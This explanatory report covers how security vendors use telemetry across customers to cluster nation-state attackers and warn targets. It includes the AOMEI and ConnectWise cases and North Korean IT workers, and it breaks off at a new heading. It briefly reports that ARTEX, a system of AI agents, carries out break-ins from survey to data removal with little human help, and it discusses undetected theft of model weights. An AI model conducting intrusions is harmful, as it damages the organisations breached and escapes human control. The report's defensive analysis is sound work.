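# Security vendors' cross-customer telemetry and nation-state activity notifications

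## What do security vendors see, and what is a nation-state notification?

Security vendors sell software and services that protect computers, accounts and networks. Many of their products send back telemetry, a running record of who signed in and from where, which programs ran, which outside addresses a machine contacted and what arrived by email. A vendor with thousands of customers can compare their records, while each customer sees only its own. When a vendor concludes from this telemetry that hackers working for a government have targeted a particular customer, it may tell that customer directly in a message called a nation-state notification.

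The arrangement is useful because a trace that looks harmless to one organisation can look suspicious to a vendor that finds it at many. Suppose a server at a small think tank contacts an unfamiliar internet address at three in the morning. The staff will probably ignore it, usually rightly, since office networks constantly produce oddities. But if the vendor finds the same address in the records of twenty customers, all working on the same trade negotiation, coincidence is unlikely. The vendor can now treat the address as an indicator of compromise, which is a trace of an attack, such as an address, a domain name or the fingerprint of a malicious file, that other defenders can search for in their own records.

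After the disclosure of React2Shell, a flaw in a popular tool for building websites, analysts at CrowdStrike, a vendor best known for software that protects laptops and servers, responded to more than 800 leads at more than 80 victims in four days (CrowdStrike, 2026). Even a victim that spotted all of its own leads, about ten on average, would have had little idea how widespread the attacks were. CrowdStrike did not attribute them all to one attacker, and working out which traces belong together is a separate and harder job.

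Microsoft (2026) argues in its Digital Defense Report that comparing email, sign-in, device and network records can reveal attack patterns that analysts would miss if they studied each kind alone. A large, well-equipped customer could do this with its own records, but it can't compare them with other customers' records unless those customers share them, whereas the vendor already has the records.

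### Four places to watch from

How much a vendor sees depends on where its product runs. Microsoft and Google are platform operators: they run the email, sign-in and storage services that attackers try to get into. Their records cover sign-in attempts, the device used for each one, changes to account settings and the flow of mail. Each organisation using a shared cloud service has its own separate space, called a tenant. Its administrators can see only their own tenant, while the operator can compare all of them.

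Microsoft says it counts more than 165 trillion security signals a day. Google's own figures, as reported in TechRadar's *Google is collecting its own security superteam to track the latest threats*, were four billion protected devices and 1.5 billion email accounts. These figures measure how much material there is to search, not the number of attacks. A platform operator also sees only what happens on its own platform. If an intruder takes a password from someone's Gmail account and then tries it on a company's own file server, Google may see the first step and miss the second.

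CrowdStrike's main product is endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that runs on customers' laptops and servers, records what happens there and flags or stops attacks. It can therefore record a malicious program starting up, which an email provider ordinarily cannot. The company's analysts then search the records of many customers for intruders that the automatic alarms missed. According to CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report*, the analysts and their software analyse seven trillion events a day, which yield 14 million daily leads and about 36,000 notifications and alerts to customers a year. That is roughly a hundred a day, or one for every 140,000 leads. The total includes alerts about criminals as well as spies. A customer quoted on CrowdStrike's product page says the alert comes as a phone call, after which his team can shut down an attack within minutes.

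EDR covers only the devices that can run it. Edge devices, such as firewalls and the appliances through which staff connect from home, usually cannot. To widen its coverage, CrowdStrike also collects sign-in records, cloud records and logs from other firms' products, so it is no longer only an "endpoint vendor", though endpoints are still where it is strongest.

Proofpoint filters email for organisations, so it sees a narrower and earlier part of an attack. It can examine who sent a message, who it was addressed to, and what its links and attachments do. IT Brief UK reported that, in its research on a group called TA584, Proofpoint tracked activity from the delivery of a message through the first code that ran afterwards, and grouped the messages into campaigns by shared attributes. If an intruder got past that stage and spent the next three months inside the network, the email filter would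 detect little of that activity.

Email security vendors are well placed to see who is targeting whom. Mitchell (2026), in *China-aligned TA416 resumes spying on EU & Mideast*, described Proofpoint's findings on a group that sent waves of email to diplomatic missions across several European countries, focusing on people and mailboxes linked to delegations to NATO and the EU. Some of the messages carried web bugs, hidden images that let the sender detect when a message is opened. A single embassy might have noticed only one odd email and deleted it, but Proofpoint could see the pattern across its customers. It could not see the same activity outside that customer base, so its report that the group had earlier run fewer operations against the EU "in its telemetry" has two possible explanations. A lull in one vendor's records can mean that the group was less active, or that it was targeting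 organisations that use another vendor's email filter.

Mandiant, an incident responder owned by Google, gets involved later than the other vendors. A victim that has found signs of a break-in, or has heard about one from somebody else, hires it to establish what happened. Its investigators examine the victim's logs, disks and any malicious software left behind. They see far fewer organisations than Microsoft does, but they see each one in depth, sometimes including what the intruder took. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of such investigations in 2025.

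Dwell time, the number of days between an attacker's entry and its detection, is also easiest to measure from this position. Mandiant's investigators can often work out the day of entry. The median across their 2025 cases was 14 days, up from 11 the year before, and the median for cyber espionage cases was 122 days. Both figures probably understate true dwell times, because they cover only break-ins that somebody eventually found and called Mandiant about, and leave out intruders nobody has found yet.

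Google now has two of these positions. It completed its purchase of Mandiant in September 2022, gaining both investigators and an intelligence staff that Google Cloud described as spread across 22 countries. Google already had its own team, the Threat Analysis Group, working on the same adversaries. Cimpanu (2021), in *Google says it tracks 270 state-sponsored groups based across 50+ countries*, reported that this team was following more than 270 government-backed groups and that Google emailed warnings to the Gmail users those groups had tried to phish.

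The two teams had kept separate records on the same adversaries under different names. Google has since combined their work in the Google Threat Intelligence Group, whose *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026) introduced a single set of names in July 2026. For example, a Russian group that had been called both APT28 and FROZENLAKE became LAKE RELIC. Google may know from running Gmail whom a group has tried to phish, and Mandiant may know what the group does once it is inside a network. An analyst with both sets of records can connect the two.

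Vendors often cannot name the actor behind an intrusion. Analysts may be confident that a set of traces belongs to one actor long before they know who that actor is, and they call such a set a threat cluster. Google labels its early-stage clusters UNC, for "uncategorized". CrowdStrike says it tracks more than 150 active clusters that do not yet meet its standards for a named adversary, alongside more than 290 named adversaries. Matching one firm's clusters with another's is difficult even when both firms are willing because, as Google Threat Intelligence Group points out, no two organisations have exactly the same visibility.

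### Warnings of targeting, warnings of compromise

Google was the first large platform to warn ordinary users that a state might be targeting them. *Security warnings for suspected state-sponsored attacks* (2012), published on 5 June, announced that Google would show a warning to a subset of users. The banner told them that state-sponsored attackers "may be attempting to compromise your account or computer". Google could base the warning on user reports or its own monitoring. It advised these users to take ordinary precautions: choosing a unique password, turning on two-step verification, updating their browser and carefully checking the address of any sign-in page.

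The other companies followed more than three years later, all within three months. Facebook announced its warnings on 16 October 2015, and within weeks they reached numerous US State Department officials who worked on Iran and the Middle East (Just Security, *Your Account May Have Been Targeted by State-Sponsored Actors*). In mid-December Twitter, which had not announced a policy, began warning some users that state-sponsored actors might be looking for their personal information, such as email addresses and phone numbers (Huddleston, *Twitter Warns Some Users of Possible ‘State-Sponsored’ Hacks*, 2015). Yahoo announced its policy on 21 December. Microsoft announced its own on 30 December, after Reuters asked about past attacks on Hotmail users whom, according to former employees, the company had not warned (CIO, *Microsoft mirrors rivals, pledges to warn customers of state-backed hacks*,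 2016).

These announcements differ in whether they warn only of targeting or also of compromise, which means that the attacker got in. Google's 2012 warning meant that someone had tried, or might be about to try, to get into the user's account, and Google stressed that the account had not necessarily been compromised. Facebook promised to warn users whose accounts an attacker had "targeted or compromised", as quoted by The Washington Times (2015), and Microsoft's *Additional steps to help keep your personal information secure* (2015) used the same two words. A user who learns of targeting should secure the account, but one who learns of compromise has to find out what the intruder read, which other accounts the stolen mail might give access to, and whether the intruder is still there.

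Microsoft explained that a notification meant the company had evidence of targeting, though the account had not necessarily been compromised. That is honest, but a recipient who gets only the general wording still doesn't know whether the account was compromised, which matters more than whether it was targeted.

The early warnings also did not name the state or set out the evidence, because the companies feared teaching attackers how to avoid detection. Just Security argues that this is tolerable for a private message meant to get someone to secure an account. A false alarm takes an hour of the recipient's time and causes some worry. If a security company wrongly accuses a named government in public, the mistake can bring retaliation or a diplomatic quarrel, so there is a case for demanding more certainty and more published evidence. The companies' own thresholds are consistent with this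 distinction. Microsoft would warn users when the evidence "reasonably suggests" a state, while Yahoo referred to strong suspicion. None of the companies published a test that an outsider could use to check either standard.

Neither kind of warning is a breach notice, which is a legal duty that generally falls on the organisation that lost control of the data. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, an organisation that learns of a breach of personal data must normally tell the regulator within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell the people concerned if the risk to them is high. The state-attack warnings of 2012 and 2015 came from company policy and concerned attacks on the customer. Google and Microsoft both said that a warning did not mean that anyone had broken into their own systems.

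A single incident can still involve both kinds of notification. A vendor's warning may be the first an organisation hears of a break-in, and what its investigators then find may oblige it to notify others. Mandiant observes that an organisation whose logs are too thin to show what the intruder took may have to assume the worst and disclose that.

### Why a copied model may go unnoticed

A thief who steals information takes a copy and leaves the original in place. For a company that develops advanced AI, one of the most valuable things to copy is a model's weights, the numbers that the model learns in training and that determine how it responds to any input. Training can take enormous amounts of computing power, but the resulting weights are stored as files, and anyone who has the files and suitable hardware can run the model. After a theft, the developer's files are unchanged and the model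 keeps answering its users, so checking for missing files would not reveal the theft.

In 44% of the ransomware cases that Mandiant investigated in 2025, the victim learned of the attack from the attackers, who wanted to be paid. A government that has stolen a model to use it has good reason to keep the theft secret. Later use of the copy may not reveal the theft either, because a thief who runs stolen weights on separate hardware sends the developer no requests. By contrast, when criminals hijack a company's paid access to an AI model, their requests run through an account that somebody can inspect. CrowdStrike describes one such campaign that sent nearly 200,000 requests in its first two minutes.

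That leaves the theft itself, which involves a sign-in, a program that reads some very large files, and the movement of those files out of the network (exfiltration). Each step may leave a trace in someone's telemetry if something was recording at that point. Mandiant's investigators have seen intruders take data from servers without logging in to them. Many servers are virtual, meaning that software on a larger physical computer simulates them, and their disks are files in a shared store. The intruders cloned those disks directly from the store and took password databases from the clones. EDR on those servers would have had nothing to record. The same method could in principle reach any unencrypted file on such a disk, including model weights.

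The owner may also have deleted the relevant logs by the time it discovers an intrusion. Many organisations keep logs for 90 days, but intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a stealthy tool that attackers plant on devices without EDR, lasted 393 days on average before anyone found them. A developer that discovered such an intruder after a year might still have all its weight files but no record of whether anyone had copied them.

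## How does a vendor recognise one attacker across many customers?

A vendor often starts to recognise an attacker from one odd event at one customer. On 28 May 2026, EDR software from ManageEngine, which sells tools for running office IT, recorded a backup program called AOMEI Backupper installing Radmin, a commercial remote-control tool. Many IT departments use Radmin, so a customer who noticed it might have assumed that a colleague had installed it. But in the same period, the same sequence of programs ran on a machine at an unconnected customer in another country.

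Santharam, Kumar D and Somasundaram (2026), in *AOMEI Backupper supply-chain compromise*, traced the installations to a tampered configuration file. AOMEI's program used the file to fetch promotional content, and the attackers changed it so the program fetched their package instead. They did this in short bursts on isolated dates and restored the genuine content straight afterwards, so anyone inspecting the file a day later would probably have found nothing wrong. The lasting evidence was in the customers' telemetry. ManageEngine published its findings in coordination with Google's *Investigating Ephemeral Supply Chain Tampering* (2026). Google and Mandiant track the activity as an uncategorised cluster, UNC7017.

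### From an odd event to a named group

Nearly everything that reaches a vendor is routine, so software has to sort it before a person looks. Slides by Lambert (2018) describe an early version of this in Microsoft's crash-reporting system, which received billions of hits a month. Each report carried a few fields, such as the program's name, its version and the exact place in the code where it failed. Software grouped reports with the same values into a bucket and flagged the bucket for closer analysis if it looked like a new problem. Security telemetry has more fields, and attackers try to look ordinary, but the first step is much the same.

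Once an analyst has a suspicious trace, the next step is to search for it in every customer's records. The analyst has to decide how precisely to describe it. A search for one file's fingerprint will miss a copy in which the attacker has changed a single character, while a search for any program that installs a remote-control tool will match the activity of thousands of ordinary IT departments. The useful description in the AOMEI case was between the two, specifying a particular backup program launching a particular installer. The analyst also has to decide how far back to search, because an address discovered today may appear in last month's records if the vendor still has them.

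CrowdStrike keeps its customers' events in a cloud database called Threat Graph, which stores each event with its connections to others. For example, it can record that one program started another, which ran under a particular user's name and contacted a particular address. Members of the company's hunting team, OverWatch, can start from the address, work back to the program that contacted it, and look for the same chain on other customers' machines. A plain list of addresses would not support this kind of search, because the address is the part an attacker can change most easily.

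The matches then go into a threat cluster. According to *Going ATOMIC* (Berninger, 2019), FireEye, the security company that then owned Mandiant, put traces in the same cluster when investigators could show a direct link between them. Clusters grow as new traces arrive, and two may merge if an investigation proves they belong together. A cluster "graduates" to a named group only when analysts understand how the attackers work at each stage of an intrusion and have tied them to a state-aligned programme or a criminal operation. In 2019 FireEye had 50 named groups and thousands of unnamed clusters.

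Microsoft labels its provisional clusters "Storm" followed by a number. A caption in Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) describes Storm actors as still developing and later receiving a name. That can take a long time. Storm-0940, the subject of that report, has been active since 2021 but still had only a number in October 2026, even though Microsoft was by then confident enough to call it aligned with the Chinese state.

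Not knowing who the attacker is hinders defenders less than one might expect. Security practitioners interviewed for Saha's (2025) dissertation considered it more important to understand an attacker's methods than to identify the group responsible. A customer can remove a back door without knowing which government was behind it. The attacker's identity matters more for anticipating what they want and for deciding whether to call the warning a nation-state notification.

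### Measuring how alike two clusters are

Until 2018 FireEye's experts compared clusters entirely by hand, as one of them told Forbes (2020), and the work needed the company's best people. This became a bottleneck because 2,000 clusters form almost two million pairs, and each new cluster adds another 2,000.

Berninger's method turns the comparison into arithmetic. FireEye kept a summary document for every cluster, divided into topics such as malware, infrastructure and methods of communication. Under each topic stood a list of terms, for example the name of a malicious program, with a count of how often investigators had recorded the group using it. The method borrows a technique that data scientists use to sort books or films by their descriptions. It first gives every term a weight, called TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency):

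weight of a term in a cluster = (the term's share of all terms in that topic) × ln(N / n)

Here N is the number of clusters, n is the number in which the term appears, and ln is the natural logarithm. The first factor rises the more often the group uses the tool, and the second falls as more of the other groups use it too. With 100 clusters, a tool found in 90 of them gets a second factor of ln(100/90), or 0.105. A tool found in only two gets ln(100/2), or 3.91, so it counts about 37 times as much if the group uses both tools equally often.

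The terms' weights within a topic then form a vector, which one can picture as an arrow, and the method measures how nearly two arrows point the same way. This is the cosine similarity:

similarity of A and B = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

The top line is A's weight for each tool multiplied by B's weight for the same tool, added up across all the tools. The bottom line is the lengths of the two arrows multiplied together. A result of 1 means the arrows point in exactly the same direction, and 0 means they have nothing in common.

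Take three clusters from the hundred. All of them use the common tool. A and B also share a rare program, P, and B has a second rare one, Q. C has a different rare program, R. If each cluster uses its own tools equally often, the first factor cancels out and only the second matters:

| Cluster | Common tool (in 90 clusters) | P (in 2) | Q (in 2) | R (in 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.105 | 3.91 | 0 | 0 |
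| B | 0.105 | 3.91 | 3.91 | 0 |
| C | 0.105 | 0 | 0 | 3.91 |

A and B have a similarity of 0.71 (about 15.3 divided by 21.7). A and C share only the common tool, so their similarity is 0.0007 (0.011 divided by 15.3). If every tool counted equally, the scores would be 0.82 and 0.50, and A and C would look plausibly related.

Because the formula divides by the arrows' lengths, a new cluster with a handful of traces can score highly against a group that analysts have followed for ten years. FireEye wanted this because one of the main uses was to match small new clusters with established groups. But a high score between two clusters with few traces may mean very little. If investigators have recorded nothing in either cluster except the same common tool, both arrows point in the same direction and the malware similarity is 1. The weighting doesn't lower this score, because there is no rarer tool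 to outweigh the common one.

The method calculates a separate similarity for each topic and then has to combine them. Analysts felt that malware and methods should matter more than server locations or target industries, but they could not agree on objective weights. FireEye decided to learn the weights from examples. It had too few, because its experts had examined only a tiny fraction of all pairs, so its data scientists made thousands of artificial clusters by drawing random samples from well-documented groups. Two samples from one group counted as a match, and two samples from different groups did not. A logistic regression then found the weights that best separated matches from non-matches. In its standard form it computes

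chance of a match = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …))

where each s is the similarity in one topic, each w is the weight learned for it, and b sets the starting point.

The artificial clusters were an ingenious way round the shortage, but they probably made the test easier than the real task. A random sample from a group's whole history mixes tools from many campaigns, so two samples will usually overlap. Real fragments of one attacker's work may come from two campaigns, years apart, with almost no tools in common. Sampling this way also assumes that the existing groups are correct. If analysts had wrongly combined two attackers, that mistake would be in the regression's training data.

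FireEye put the system into use in December 2018, and Berninger credits it with helping to discover, inform or justify dozens of merges within a few months, though analysts still made the decisions. The weaknesses he lists include inconsistent data entry, facts about attackers that were missing from the documents and, most important, dates that showed when somebody recorded an activity rather than when it happened, so an attacker's tools from five years ago could look as current as those from last week.

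### Guessing the actor during an attack

Comparing clusters takes time, and a customer with an intruder in its network may have only minutes to respond. In 2021, Microsoft described a model that uses an attacker's techniques to estimate who is behind an attack while it is still going on. A combination of techniques might identify the attacker, though a single technique very rarely does.

The model is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect events that affect each other's probability. Each technique is a variable X that equals 1 if Microsoft has observed it and 0 if it has not. Another variable, Y, stands for the actor. The network gives the probability of any combination of them:

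P(X₁, …, Xₙ, Y) = P(Y | Pa(Y)) × P(X₁ | Pa(X₁)) × … × P(Xₙ | Pa(Xₙ))

Pa(X) means the "parents" of X, the variables with arrows leading into it. The vertical bar means "given". For example, the probability that an intruder switches off the antivirus software might depend on whether the intruder has already scanned the network and copied tools onto the machine.

As an invented example, suppose there is a 1% chance, before analysts look at the evidence, that Actor X is behind an intrusion. They then see a technique that Actor X uses six times as often as other intruders do. The odds rise from 1:99 to 6:99, or about a 6% chance. A second such technique raises it to 27% and a third to 69%. This calculation assumes the techniques are independent, but often they aren't. If nearly every intruder who uses the second technique also goes on to use the third, seeing the third adds almost nothing, and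 the estimate should stay near 27%. The arrows in the network represent these dependencies so that analysts don't count the same evidence twice.

Microsoft trained the model on past incidents that analysts had tied to a group. These were few compared with the number of possible techniques, so analysts also supplied expectations about which techniques tend to follow one another and how strongly. The level of detail mattered here too, because "moved to another machine" describes almost every intruder, while one file's fingerprint may never appear again. The model can still produce a result when nobody knows whether a certain step took place, because it adds up the probabilities of both possibilities.

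In Microsoft's example, an attacker broke into a device through Remote Desktop, a Windows feature for working on a computer from elsewhere, and copied tools onto it. The model's estimate passed the alert threshold two minutes into the attack. Analysts confirmed the finding and told the customer, who stopped the intruder before any files were encrypted. The attacker was a criminal ransomware gang. Such gangs tend to repeat the same steps in a hurry, which gives the model much more evidence than a patient spy who does one unusual thing a month. The example shows that the model can work quickly, but Microsoft gave no error rate, so it doesn't show how often the model names the wrong group.

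Both companies' descriptions are several years old, and their current systems may differ. Microsoft (2022) later reported adding machine learning to its EDR product to judge early in an attack whether particular files, accounts and devices are malicious, which can help before anyone has a theory about who the attacker is. That year it also opened a broader hunting service, Defender Experts for Hunting, whose analysts search customers' device, email, cloud and sign-in records. Outside the companies, Saha built a system called ADAPT that groups the files attackers use, including both programs and documents. Including documents makes sense because an attacker who borrows someone else's malware may still write the lure that persuades the victim to open it.

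### The ConnectWise campaign

An attack in October 2026 shows how much a vendor's view depends on where it collects its telemetry. ConnectWise sells software to managed service providers, which run IT for other businesses. Its Cloud Backup product copies a business's Microsoft 365 email and files. The product needs permission to read them, and to write to them when it restores a copy. Each customer grants this permission once. From then on the application signs in as itself with a credential that ConnectWise holds, so nobody types a password or confirms a code on a phone.

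On 15 October, someone else was using that credential. IntelFusions' *Stolen ConnectWise backup credential opens 162 M365 tenants* (2026) reports findings from Huntress, a security vendor that monitors customers' Microsoft 365 accounts. Between 06:13 and 08:34 UTC, the backup application requested access from a hosting company's address, although its genuine requests normally came from inside Microsoft's cloud. The requests moved from tenant to tenant a few seconds apart, which suggested a script working through a list.

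Each customer could see, at most, that an application it had approved had signed in from an unfamiliar place. ConnectWise could see even less. Its technology chief, David Raissipour, told Kovar (2026) in *ConnectWise CTO* that the company has no view of its customers' tenants, because an impostor using the application's identity connects directly to Microsoft. Huntress could compare only the tenants it protects. But every request had to pass through Microsoft's sign-in service, whichever security products the customer had bought, so Microsoft could search for the address once and list all the tenants where it appeared.

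The failed attempts also revealed whom the attacker wanted to reach. Huntress found a second wave aimed at 16 of its customers, all in policy, national security, trade or critical minerals. Decipher's *Ongoing Microsoft 365 Campaign Abuses ConnectWise App* (2026) reported that most of them used no ConnectWise products, so their tenants had no application for the attacker to impersonate. Any one of these organisations, on its own, would have seen only a meaningless error.

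Published figures for the size of the campaign vary widely, largely because they measure different things. One of the figures below comes from Kovar's interview, and the others come from Kapko (2026), *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*, and Heaton (2026), *Your backup tool can read every mailbox. This week someone else did*.

| Figure | Who counted | What it covers | Reported by |
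|---|---|---|---|
| More than 2,250 tenants | Microsoft | Tenants that the attackers "reached" | Kapko |
| 162 tenants by 16 October | Huntress | Confirmed unauthorised sign-ins | Heaton |
| Almost 1,000 tenants | Huntress | Sign-in activity from the same address | Heaton |
| More than 151,000 failures | Microsoft | Password guesses against 327 accounts at eight organisations | Kapko |
| More than 2,300 partners | ConnectWise | Service providers that lost Cloud Backup during the shutdown | Kovar |

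"Reached" is ambiguous. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Links ConnectWise Cloud Backup Compromise to AI-Assisted Attacks* (2026) took it to mean attempted sign-ins, which is the safer reading. Microsoft said it had seen broad successful sign-ins on 15 October, but Kapko notes that it did not say how many customers were compromised, and that a successful sign-in did not necessarily mean anyone had read or taken data. Huntress found no sign of access to mail or files in the one audit log it examined in detail, but that log does not record some kinds of directory lookup.

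Microsoft also wrote that the attackers reached the 2,250 tenants at 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute. It is probably wrong to divide that rate across all the tenants, which would give each about 1.3 attempts a minute, few enough to overlook. Kapko reports the same 2,900 as the peak rate of failed password guesses against just eight organisations in the days before, an average of more than 360 a minute each. And if the attackers had worked through all 2,250 tenants during the period that Huntress recorded, they would have needed to try only about 16 tenants a minute.

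Any of the eight organisations could have spotted the password guessing without help. Greig (2026), in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*, reports more than 111,000 failures on 11 October alone, and almost 98% of all the activity consisted of account-locked responses. Comparing activity across tenants helped a great deal with the sign-ins through the backup application, which were less conspicuous.

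That comparison also let Microsoft identify Storm-0940 as the probable attacker. Microsoft had recorded the password guessing between 10 and 14 October and tied it to Storm-0940, which has a long history of guessing passwords and then adding its own credentials to trusted applications. On 16 October ConnectWise shared an address from the new attack. According to IntelFusions' *China-aligned hackers used AI agents in ConnectWise breach* (2026), it exactly matched the address behind the guessing.

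An exact match within a few days is good evidence that the same machine took part in both attacks, but weaker evidence that the same people did. Microsoft (2024) found that Storm-0940 often used passwords collected by a separate network of hijacked devices, sometimes on the day the network obtained them. Microsoft inferred that the two sets of operators worked closely together, but continued to track them as two clusters. Huntress declined to link two phases of the ConnectWise attack. At 03:44 UTC on 15 October, another ConnectWise application had made itself an administrator of one customer's tenant and added new credentials to two other programs within about five minutes. The log contained no source address, and the hosting company's address first appeared two and a half hours later.

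It remains unclear who raised the first alarm. Jones (2026), in *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service as hacker targets Microsoft 365 users*, dates the first detection to Wednesday 14 October but does not say who made it. Burke (2026), in *ConnectWise CTO Sees ‘Light At End Of Tunnel’*, says ConnectWise opened its investigation that day, while McCallion (2026), in *ConnectWise breach*, dates the detection to 16 October. Time zones may explain part of the difference, since 03:44 UTC on the 15th was late evening on the 14th at ConnectWise's head office in Florida.

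The order of the public statements is clearer. Huntress published its findings on 16 October, and Security Buzz's *One Stolen ConnectWise Credential Reached Nearly 1,000 Microsoft 365 Tenants* (2026) dates ConnectWise's first advisory to the same day. Microsoft confirmed on 17 October that it was tracking the attack. Greig writes that ConnectWise shut down its services after warnings from Microsoft and other security companies, but any of them could have warned ConnectWise privately before publishing. The case is therefore strong evidence that the operator of the sign-in service could see the whole campaign, though much weaker evidence that the operator saw it first.

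Seeing an attack across many customers is less useful when the attacker moves quickly. In several attacks, Storm-0940 went from first targeting an organisation to holding privileged access in under three hours. It used ARTEX, an open-source system in which AI agents carry out a break-in, from initial survey to data removal, with little human help. Huntress' *AI, Scripts, Operator* described the company's telemetry as consistent with scripted tools steered by a person. Either way, a vendor that needed until the next day to connect the tenants could tell customers what had happened but not prevent it. ConnectWise did later cut off the attackers by revoking the credential. Raissipour told Haranas (2026), in *ConnectWise CTO On Cloud Backup Cyberattack, M365 Update*, that some further attempts followed and all failed.

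### North Korean workers with real jobs

CrowdStrike's pursuit of FAMOUS CHOLLIMA, its name for a North Korean group, was harder in one respect because employers had given the intruders access. North Korean IT workers apply for remote jobs under false or stolen identities, and the companies that hire them send them laptops and create accounts for them. There is no break-in to detect, and on an ordinary day the telemetry shows an employee signing in with the right password.

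CrowdStrike's incident responders handled the first of several such cases in April 2024. The company linked the group to more than 30 American firms, in industries including aerospace, defence, retail and technology. In its 2024 threat hunting report, CrowdStrike raised the total to more than 100 companies, most of them American technology companies. In the 2025 edition, it reported more than 320 in the previous twelve months, an increase of 220%.

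The search depended on small habits that the workers had in common. Many installed remote-control programs such as AnyDesk and RustDesk on their company laptops, so that somebody far away could operate a machine that appeared to be in the United States. In a calculation like FireEye's, each of those programs would carry little weight, since thousands of honest employees use them. The combination of a new remote hire, one or more of these tools, and connections from addresses that also turned up at other employers stood out. A company with one such worker would have had trouble telling that person from a careless contractor, but CrowdStrike could compare the worker's laptop with laptops at other companies.

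The growth from 30 firms to more than 320 does not measure how fast the scheme grew, because after the first cases CrowdStrike knew what to look for and publicity gave employers a reason to check their own staff. Both would have raised the count even if North Korea had placed no more workers than before. The figures also come from CrowdStrike, which sells this kind of search. Still, it would be hard to trace the scheme from one investigation to hundreds of employers without records from many customers.

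### How recognition goes wrong

A shared tool can make two attackers look like one. Anyone could download ARTEX, and a financially motivated, Chinese-speaking operator used it against South Korean banks at about the same time as Storm-0940 was using it elsewhere. IntelFusions notes that Microsoft does not link the two. If an analyst had seen ARTEX in only two of 100 clusters, it would have been reasonable to find the overlap striking. If the tool then spread to 30 of them, its weight would fall from 3.91 to 1.20. FireEye's method lowers the weight automatically, but only after investigators have recorded the new cases, so a tool that has just begun to spread still has a high weight. AI agents may add to the problem. If the software chooses the next step, two unrelated operators may leave similar sequences of techniques, and a model like Microsoft's depends on differences between those sequences.

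Shared flaws cause the same confusion. *Enhanced Attribution*, a set of slides on the difficulty of naming attackers, gives the example of a flaw in Microsoft software that attackers were exploiting in early 2014. CrowdStrike attributed the activity to Aurora Panda, Symantec to Hidden Lynx, and Raytheon to DeputyDog and EphemeralHydra. Some of these may be different names for the same people, but researchers also published code for the attack that spring, and after that, use of the flaw no longer identified any particular attacker.

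Two attackers may be in the same network at the same time. Microsoft (2026) described an intrusion in which its investigators found the work of Storm-2603 alongside custom back doors and a method of hiding inside trusted software that they did not associate with that group. These turned out to belong to a second attacker. If the investigators had put everything in one cluster, the victim might have removed one intruder and believed the job finished. Storm-2603's profile would also have included the second attacker's habits, which could have misled investigators in later comparisons.

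Vendors can also make the opposite mistake and treat one attacker as several, which happens more easily when the attacker uses new infrastructure for each victim. This does less harm to the records, since analysts can merge two clusters later more easily than they can separate a wrongly merged one. But it can delay a vendor in realising that ten small incidents are one campaign, and FireEye accepts some of that delay by insisting on proof before it merges clusters.

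False positives are mainly a problem of scale. If CrowdStrike wrongly passed on one in 100,000 of its 14 million daily leads, it would send 140 false alarms a day, more than all the alerts it sends now. This is why the vendors have people review alerts before they reach customers, even though people are slow. A mistaken alert in the AOMEI case would have wasted an IT department's afternoon, but one in a search for North Korean workers could lead an employer to suspect an honest contractor who lives abroad and uses AnyDesk.

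## How are targets warned, and do the warnings work?

After an analyst approves a warning, the vendor still has to get it to somebody who can act on it. The message may go to an unread mailbox. The recipient may mistake it for a scam, or believe it but not know what to do next. Knake (2025) studied these failures in *Improving Private Sector Cyber Victim Notification and Support* for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Microsoft paid for the work, and employees of Microsoft, Google and Apple sat on the working group that advised him, so the study probably reflects the senders' experience better than the recipients'.

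### How each vendor delivers a warning

Microsoft's policy is to send a nation-state notification whenever it observes a state-backed group targeting or compromising an organisation or individual account holder. According to Microsoft (2021), the message contains the information the customer needs to investigate. Microsoft still described this as its normal practice in *Midnight Blizzard conducts large scale spear phishing campaign using RDP files* (2024). The policy does not cover attacks that Microsoft has missed or not yet linked to a state.

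At first Microsoft warned its business customers by email. Vumetric's *Microsoft to alert enterprise security teams when nation-state attackers target their employees* (2021) reported that in February 2021 Microsoft announced an additional alert in the security portal, the website where a customer's security staff review suspicious activity. A portal alert is harder to fake than an email because the recipient sees it only after signing in to a familiar site. It also reaches a whole team rather than one employee who may be on holiday. But someone has to check the portal, and an intruder who has taken over an administrator's account may be able to read the alert too. Knake recommends keeping warnings off any device or account that the attacker may control, a rule the US Department of Defense already applies to its own incident reports.

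A small campaign or charity may have no security staff to watch a portal. In August 2018 Microsoft launched AccountGuard, a free service for political campaigns, parties and groups that work on democracy. In roughly its first year, it raised alerts about 781 state attacks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Alerts 10,000 Customers of Nation State Attacks*. About 95% of the targets were in the United States, although the service was available in 26 countries. That share may reflect where organisations had signed up as much as where attackers were most active.

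Google shows its warning to the account holder and, if the account belongs to an organisation, tells the administrators. It sends warnings even when it has blocked the attack. Google's *Countering threats from Iran* (2021) explains that the company sends them in batches, some time after it detects an attack, so that attackers cannot track its defences.

An attacker could send a phishing email to his own Gmail account as well as to his targets. If Google warned every recipient within a minute, he would see the warning and know that something about the email had led Google to detect it. He could then change one feature at a time until the warnings stopped. He would learn much less from a warning sent later, along with many others about several different groups. The delay hardly matters if Google has blocked the email, but it matters a great deal if a target has already typed a password into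 the attacker's page. Google has not said how long it may hold a warning before sending a batch.

CrowdStrike's notices go to customers who pay its analysts to hunt for intruders, so the recipient knows the sender and expects to hear from it. CrowdStrike has used a simulated attack from a public test of security products to show what the notices contain. The simulated intruder got in through a phishing email and moved to two more machines. The analysts linked the bursts of activity on those machines and wrote a single account of the intrusion, which the company says a real customer would have had within minutes. The analysts only observed the test, so that timing is a sales claim and not a measurement from a real attack. Customers can also set up the system to cut an affected computer off from the network automatically when a notice is issued.

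Mandiant has a harder job when it warns a company that isn't a client. While investigating one break-in, its staff may find signs that the same attacker is inside another company, where Mandiant may have no software, no account page to show a banner on and no contact who recognises its name. It then has to persuade a stranger that its unexpected call isn't a sales pitch. Members of Knake's working group said that, with large customers, a salesperson the customer already deals with can be a good messenger. Mandiant's owner, Google, will have salespeople who deal with some of these companies, but small businesses often buy their services through a web form or a reseller and have no such contact.

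### How many warnings go out

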